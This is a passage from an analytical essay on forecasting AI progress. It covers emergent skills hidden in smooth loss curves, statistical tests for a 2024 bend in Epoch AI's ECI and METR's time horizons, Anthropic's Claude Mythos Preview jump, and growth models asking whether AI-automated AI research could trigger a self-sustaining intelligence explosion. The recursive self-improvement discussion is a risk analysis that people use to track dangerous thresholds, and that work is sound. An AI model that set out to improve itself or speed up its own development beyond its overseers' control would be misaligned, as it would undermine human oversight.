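Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and any one skill affects very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. An average loss of 2 would then fall by 0.0002, or 0.01%. A model could gain the skill suddenly with no noticeable change in its loss curve.

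A smooth curve could consist entirely of such jumps. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns very many separate skills, each more or less all at once and the most useful first. The model's total error then falls smoothly for the same reason that the cost of a product with 100 independent components does. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the idea worth studying, though nobody has shown that language divides into separate skills like this.

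On this view, scaling laws can predict the average correctly without predicting which skill comes next. A general score such as the ECI has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it combines dozens of tests. To predict when a particular ability will appear, forecasters need to measure that ability, and most importantly to find out whether today's models ever succeed. If models succeed once in a thousand attempts, forecasters can track the success rate as models improve. If they never succeed, a smooth loss curve is compatible with success next year or in ten years.

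## Whether AI progress has already changed pace

A broad measure of AI progress can show whether progress as a whole has sped up, though not when a particular skill will appear. The two most cited, the ECI and METR's time horizon, have both risen faster since 2024. Researchers disagree about how large that speed-up was, whether it extends beyond coding and mathematics, and whether a model released in April 2026 began another speed-up.

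### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a record on release and compared a single straight line with a line that bends once. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest errors. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

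A line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't, so Epoch AI also used two standard scores that penalise extra adjustable numbers. One favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1. That is fairly good evidence of a bend from 17 data points, but the size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

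The method also produces false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the paper's threshold of a doubling. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and look for other evidence.

METR's time horizons suggest a larger change. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days on data since 2024. METR later corrected the table, lowering recent horizons by up to a fifth. If only the newest horizons fell by that much, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 93. The choice of method affects the estimate more than the correction does. When Epoch AI applied its bend test to an older set of METR's results, it found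 an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

The choice of which years to use when estimating the trend can move a forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, an AI system would reach month-long tasks in about 11 months, in January 2027. If each takes 207 days, it would take about 26 months, until spring 2028. Both forecasts use METR's measurements and assume exponential growth.

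Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows of past data gave better forecasts for ordinary technologies, but that result depends on the underlying pace staying fairly stable. If the pace of AI progress changed in 2024, including earlier years biases the forecast towards a rate that no longer applies. If it didn't, using only the years since 2024 discards useful data and bases the forecast on a handful of models.

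### Eight curves tested on later data

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a harder test. It fitted eight curves to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

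In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined lines | Can change once |
| Line with slow acceleration | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
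| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The doubling time is constant if the logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line, and it keeps shrinking if the logarithm grows exponentially. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison can't test S-curves like the one the Pennsylvania team fitted to METR's data.

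The test uses an expanding window, so each forecast uses only the data available at the time. Suppose a score starts at 100 and rises by 4 points every six months for two years, then by 8 points every six months. At each step, a forecaster fits a straight line and a line that can bend, and uses each to predict the next score.

| Data up to | Next score | Straight line predicts | Line that can bend predicts |
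|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 124 | 120 | 120 |
| Month 30 | 132 | 126.7 | 132 |
| Month 36 | 140 | 134.3 | 140 |

Neither line predicts the change when it happens. Afterwards the straight line's predictions stay too low because it still has to fit the first two years. But adding a bend too readily can also make predictions worse. If the 124 had been a fluke and the next score had returned to the old trend, which would also have meant 124, the line with a bend would have been 8 points too high and the straight line less than 3 points too high.

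Epoch AI started its windows in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for time horizons, and added one model at a time. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

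Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a lead and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration.

The winning curve depends partly on hindsight. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. So the test is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

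Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as two straight lines on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply one change of pace and steady progress since, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster.

The fitted bend in the ECI comes in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, but that doesn't rule them out as the cause of the faster growth. The two parts of a bent line have to meet, so the line can't show a jump. On the lines Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, reasoning models stood at 137.3 in September 2024 and non-reasoning models at 132.6, a lead of about nine months of progress at the slower pace. Extended backwards, the faster line meets the slower one in February 2024. A single bend fitted to a jump followed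 by faster growth would therefore tend to fall some months before the jump.

The evidence doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Within a few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI groups these changes under the label "reasoning models" and doesn't try to separate their effects. In its September data, the record score for non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11 points in the following year, so part of the acceleration happened without reasoning models.

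The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures that show it rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML also involves coding, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't focused on in training. That could explain why it shows no acceleration. WeirdML's result is weak evidence, though, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

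### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, includes evidence of a second acceleration. For the card, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then took the Anthropic models that had set a new company record, split them at a chosen date, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

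Anthropic tried a split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Most of that range probably comes from dividing one jump by different lengths of time. Anthropic later calculated that its record had risen by 13.6 AECI points a year up to Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had been exactly on the line, the score would have risen by 10.8 points in the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Mythos Preview, which is 2.2 times the old pace. From Opus 4.6 (February), it would have risen by 8.1 points in two months, or 3.6 times the old pace.

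One model can't show whether progress has jumped once or become faster for good. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next release after Mythos Preview, came nine days later and was only 1 point above the old trend line, within the usual scatter. That fits a one-off jump, but it isn't a strong test. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't raise the company's record, and it came far too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it.

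Anthropic cautioned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score had large error bars and could have been higher or lower with a different reasonable choice of benchmarks. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance. The public can't check this attribution because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more of them.

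Even if Anthropic sped up, the industry as a whole may not have. The table Epoch AI used in September omits Mythos Preview but includes other Anthropic models. In April, Opus 4.7 was 3.9 points below the trend line for record-setting reasoning models from all companies, or more than three months behind. In June, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it. A company that has fallen a few months behind can jump well ahead of its own trend just by catching up. The AECI and the ECI are different scales, so we can't calculate how much of Anthropic's jump this explains.

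On the ECI, the wider record looks more like one change of pace followed by two years of steady progress than a continuous acceleration. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The average for non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025 was about 6 points a year. If 2024 had begun a continuous acceleration, later scores should have risen above the straight line, and they hadn't.

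The evidence of a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of them test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were about equal, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

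The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so Epoch AI warns that extra spending, rather than greater ability, may explain the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program. Its maintainers had already checked it with several other AI tools.

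### Whether the scales themselves could have bent

The ECI and METR's time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, and their agreement is part of why it looks convincing. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this agreement may be weak evidence, because the same flaw could have distorted both scales.

AI capability has no unit that means the same thing everywhere on the scale, as temperature does. The ECI's unit comes from assuming that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve as models improve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on any one benchmark is half as large a gain as going from 50% to 88%. If real benchmarks don't follow that curve, the ECI will still usually rank models correctly, but the distances between them may be wrong.

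The mix of benchmarks also changed. Many new ones have appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Suppose models always improve by 17 points a year at reasoning and by 5 at everything else. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to three-quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year, even though models aren't improving faster at anything. The ECI's formula is more complicated than a weighted average, but a change in the mix of benchmarks could also make it rise faster.

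Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He suspects a similar problem where METR's original suite moves from very short tasks to much longer ones. The best models' share of completed tasks started rising faster once it reached about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

Jobs with many steps can exaggerate small improvements, just as all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can. On this account, both measures sped up because they began to include reasoning models' results on reasoning tests. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with this account.

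Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. If newer benchmarks do separate models more sharply, the acceleration could still be real, because the ECI's formula is designed to allow for that difference. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because they are too easy for most of the models in the data.

The best reply compares reasoning and non-reasoning models released in the same months. In December 2024, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in Epoch AI's table, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which set that month's record for non-reasoning models, scored 135.2. A distorted scale could exaggerate that gap, but o1 still had to do better on the tests. However, progress in non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024, so part of the acceleration could come from new benchmarks stretching the scale for every model.

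The gap between o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash makes a real jump in 2024 likely, at least on the kinds of tasks these benchmarks cover. It is much weaker evidence that growth was faster afterward. No record-setting non-reasoning model scored above 138, and nearly all the growth at 14 points a year happened above that level. We therefore can't compare reasoning and non-reasoning models on that part of the scale, and the change of pace could be smaller than it looks.

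Lewis's objection also applies to claims that progress has been steady. If benchmark designers keep up with models by making tests that cover ever wider ranges of difficulty, a real acceleration could appear as a straight line. The steady rise of 14 points a year since 2024 helps predict future ECI scores, but it is weaker evidence that models' underlying abilities have improved at a constant rate.

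### The limits of METR's tasks

METR's horizons were little help in settling whether Mythos Preview marked another change of pace, because METR's suite had begun to run out of tasks that were difficult for the best models. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5. Its horizon is 4.8 hours, with a range from 1.8 to 20 hours, in a METR table that Epoch AI reproduces.

The formula can also give strange results near the top of the range. According to Lewis, if the data were changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would fall by about 25%, even though it would have completed more tasks. With perfect scores on short tasks, the fitted curve has to drop more steeply to match the failures on long ones, so it passes 50% at a shorter length.

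METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours. If horizons had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 19 hours by the April announcement. Doubling every 207 days would have brought them to about 15. Both models' results are uncertain, so a lower bound of 16 hours isn't enough to determine which pace was right or whether Mythos Preview was far above either trend.

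The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 let it measure more capable models. To compare earlier and later rates of progress, though, METR also needs results from older models on the same tasks. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up over the year to October 2026 covers only one developer.

The ECI can keep rising as long as people make harder benchmarks, so it is the better series for spotting the next change. By extending its trend line, Epoch AI projects an ECI of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. That interval covers more than eight months of progress at the current pace, so a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, which was five months, could fall inside it.

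## Whether AI that does AI research creates a threshold

Epoch AI's projection for January 2027 assumes that AI keeps improving at the pace of the past two years. Progress could be faster if AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, because each better system would help build the next one sooner.

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument is a good reason to expect feedback, but it leaves out how much harder each improvement might be than the last. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress will keep slowing even with a brilliant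 designer.

### How strong the feedback has to be

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, even if companies got no more chips. A standard equation from the economics of growth shows what this would take:

A′/A = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the capability of AI software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The parameter λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 52%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter β is how much harder ideas become to find as capability grows. If β is 0.4, each doubling of capability cuts the growth from the same effort by about 24%.

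Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, so effort rises with capability. If E is proportional to A, then

A′ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with b = λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1. The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months.

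| β | λ/β | Sixth doubling takes | Eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 20 months | 34 months |

The mechanism resembles Kremer's feedback between population and ideas. Unlike a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when k is below 1, research with a ratio below 1 keeps producing better AI, but more and more slowly. For years, progress with a ratio just above 1 would look very much like progress with a ratio just below it.

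Researchers can estimate λ/β from history, because it equals how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, the ratio is 1.5. Epoch AI researchers estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and most of their other estimates were above 1.

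Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a ratio above 1 is about 58%. They estimated that once AI could do all of the research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months.

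A 58% chance is only slightly better than even, and the data behind it are poor. Nobody has a good measure of research effort, so the estimates rely on stand-ins such as counts of authors or contributors. If effort grew 1.5 times as fast as the researchers assumed, a ratio of 1.4 would fall to 0.93, below the threshold of 1. Computing power also grew alongside the number of researchers and may explain some of the progress. Chess programs and logic solvers may also be poor guides to language models, which cost far more to train and test.

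### Work that AI can't speed up

The equation also assumes that AI can speed up all of the work. Suppose a new model takes three months of research, then three months of training that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the next model takes 3.3 months instead of six. Even if the research takes no time, the model still takes three months, so AI can at most double the overall speed when it can't speed up half the work.

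More generally, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed is

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can speed up only 90% of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, and the feedback weakens long before that limit. Suppose λ/β is 1.5. At the start, AI that is 1% faster raises total effort by 0.9%, and 0.9 × 1.5 is 1.35, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. Once AI does its share 4.5 times as fast, that share takes up only two-thirds of the total time. Another 1% then raises effort by 0.67%, and 0.67 × 1.5 is 1. Beyond that point growth starts to slow, though research is only 3.3 times as fast as it was at the start.

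The strength of the feedback is λ/β multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort when AI improves by 1%. It was close to zero when AI systems were no use to researchers, and it rises as AI takes over more of the work. When it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If the remaining tasks become a bottleneck, the strength can fall below 1 again.

The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand researchers sharing the same chips can't run a thousand times as many tests as one could. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get around part of this problem, for instance by running smaller experiments. Later models could also take over tasks that today's models can't do. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody knows how far small experiments can replace large ones.

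Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, uses the amount of code researchers produce to estimate how much AI already helps them (Kwa 2026). He starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If other work had taken up half of everyone's time and were a strict bottleneck, staff could have used at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests either that coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of their time or that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

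Kwa's conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI systems can write long code that nobody needs. A reader commenting on his note suggests that, now that code is easier to produce, teams may try out more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

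Staff estimates of their own productivity are harder still to interpret. Anthropic employees reported in the spring that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if each technical employee could instead fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

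There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer. People may be no better at judging the tools' effect now, even though the tools have improved a lot since then.

### What METR found at Anthropic

People who discuss AI improving itself often confuse three claims: that AI speeds up research, that the speed-up compounds, and that progress has crossed a threshold beyond which it sustains its own acceleration. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which mainly supports the first claim.

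METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account at length. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of staff numbers and code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

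METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Press reports cite both ranges, and thezvi calls the wider one a confidence interval, but METR presents it as a judgement based on everything it saw.

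The statistical interval leaves out a lot of uncertainty. When METR varied the choices behind its analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore be catching up, which fits METR's warning that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

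NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. It also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept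 to its old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without using AI.

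So far AI mostly helps people do research and rarely does it alone. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is twice the estimate they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Still, a 12-fold personal gain and a doubled overall pace could both be true. By the bottleneck formula, that would happen if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

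The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how quickly models are improving at other tasks. But METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what was behind the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is sensible, but it also suits the interests of a company about to sell shares to the public. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was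 hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

METR has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026), its review of the February report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR published its review of the August report on the same day as the November assessment. That review said the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

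The size of the speed-up surprised some close observers. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their change of mind is more believable because it goes against their earlier forecasts. Still, the claim that AI speeds up research at Anthropic is much safer than the claim that the pace of progress has doubled, since a factor of 1.3 would be enough to support the first.

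### Whether the speed-up compounds

A speed-up can be large without compounding. Suppose research effort has been doubling every 18 months and capability every 12, and AI assistance then doubles everyone's effort once. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes 52% faster. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so over several years the pace drifts back to one doubling every 12 months. Capability ends up about 18 months ahead of where it would have been, and the lead stops growing. On a chart covering only a year or two, this temporary speed-up would be very hard to tell from a lasting change of pace.

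If the speed-up compounds, each better model makes research faster again, so the growth rate should keep rising. Two estimates for Anthropic, published six weeks apart in the autumn of 2026, don't show that the rate rose in that time. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, according to thezvi, and METR's later figure was 1.9. But "at least 1.5" is compatible with 1.9, and METR's figure includes extra models.

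Ramez Naam reads the wider record as evidence against compounding. He thinks AI progress got faster but did not keep accelerating, which it should have done if AI were improving itself in an accelerating loop. The ECI supports his view, since the record score for public models has followed a straight line since the change of pace in 2024.

Naam's argument works well against a strong loop but badly against a weak one. In the top row of the table, where λ/β is 1.5 and AI does all the research, capability after two years is only about two months ahead of where steady growth would have put it. A lead that small would be too small to detect given Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record score. The straight line also comes from released models, while METR's case depends partly on unreleased ones.

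The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that METR's figure marks the start of an explosion. In that row of the table, the growth rate rises by only about 15% in the first year, far short of doubling. If Anthropic's pace really doubled in a year, most of the gain probably came from AI becoming useful for many more kinds of research work. That kind of gain can continue only until there are no new tasks for AI to take over.

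Revenue, another series that people cite, shows how a total can accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total.

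### Whether progress has crossed a threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An earlier version of the policy defined that threshold as two years' worth of past progress in one year. It is a sensible trigger for precautions, but it doesn't mark a qualitative change in how the system behaves, because a company can reach it by progressing twice as fast as before, without any self-sustaining loop.

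Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and METR's later findings don't contradict this. In the growth equation, if human effort and computing power keep growing as before, feedback of strength F eventually makes progress 1/(1 − F) times as fast as it would be without feedback. This closely resembles the 1/(1 − k) formula for a nuclear pile below the threshold. A strength of 0.5 would double the pace, and 0.9 would make it ten times as fast. In both cases the acceleration eventually stops, and progress still depends on companies adding people and chips.

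So a doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with feedback well below the threshold. It doesn't show that the feedback strength is 0.5, because the formula describes the pace reached after many years, and Anthropic's methods were changing month by month. But it means that progress could become several times faster than today without crossing the threshold. That might matter almost as much as an explosion to governments and companies with little time to react.

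People also still choose which goals to pursue, which may be the hardest part of the work to hand over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. If choosing goals stays slow, it could hold back the rest of the research and keep the feedback weak.

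Some forecasters expect that gap to close soon. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Todd extended that trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a share can't exceed 100%, so this curve must be S-shaped, and it's hard to predict from the early part of an S-curve how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

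In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Their involvement is good evidence that people inside and outside the companies take the possibility seriously. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. But these extrapolations don't establish when AI would cross the threshold, because that also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need.

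Anthropic can estimate these things better than outsiders can. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish in the coming weeks an analysis of its pace of progress, including how it stands against its scaling policy. The most useful figure to include would be how much more the same researchers achieve, with the same computing power, when they switch from one model to the next.

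## Whether a break can be forecast

Most forecasters will never see the internal figures that Anthropic could use to judge how close it is to a threshold. But outsiders had good warning of some past breaks, most clearly the intercontinental missile.

### A faster trend below the record

Until 1957, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the record at 288 knots in 1945, the speed of an airliner that could have carried a bomb. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7 missile, which probably averaged about 10,000 knots. The delivery time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

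People who followed rockets could have calculated the size of this jump years earlier. A ballistic missile's engines fire only at the start of the flight, and then it coasts like a thrown ball, so it has to be fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at the best angle has

ground speed = √(g × range / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 km, so a missile has to cover the ground at about 7,000 knots or it lands in the sea. That is 24 times the 1945 record. Record speeds had been rising by roughly 18 knots a year, so the first missile to get across was almost certain to be centuries ahead of the trend.

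The date was harder to predict. In 1944 Germany's V-2 rocket could fly about 320 km, which by the same formula means a ground speed of about 2,400 knots. It was already eight times as fast as any aircraft that could cross the Atlantic, but its range had to grow eightfold before it could make the crossing. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. But Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told senators in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years.

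A technology that improves faster doesn't cause a jump if it can compete from the start. Suppose an old technology scores 100 and improves by 2% a year, while a new one scores 10 and improves by 20%. The new one takes the lead after about 14 years. The record then grows faster, but it doesn't jump. If something keeps the new technology from competing until year 20, it enters with a score of 383 against the old one's 149, a jump equal to 48 years of progress at the old rate.

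Range was the barrier for missiles, as it had been for aircraft before 1919. For AI, the barrier might be reliability. Suppose a company can't let an AI system handle insurance claims alone until it makes fewer than one serious error per thousand claims. Once the system meets that standard, several years of gains in speed and cost could affect the company's output all at once. If the system now makes eight serious errors per thousand and the rate halves every year, it will reach the standard in about three years. A forecaster who tracked only the company's output would not see the jump coming.

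Forecasters can use this method only if they can see the faster trend. The first reasoning model was already ahead of the ECI record when OpenAI released it in September 2024, so only OpenAI's staff had a chance to watch reasoning models catch up. Physicists had almost as little warning of the big jump in superconductors, because they had found the first copper oxide superconductor only a year earlier.

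### Critical slowing down

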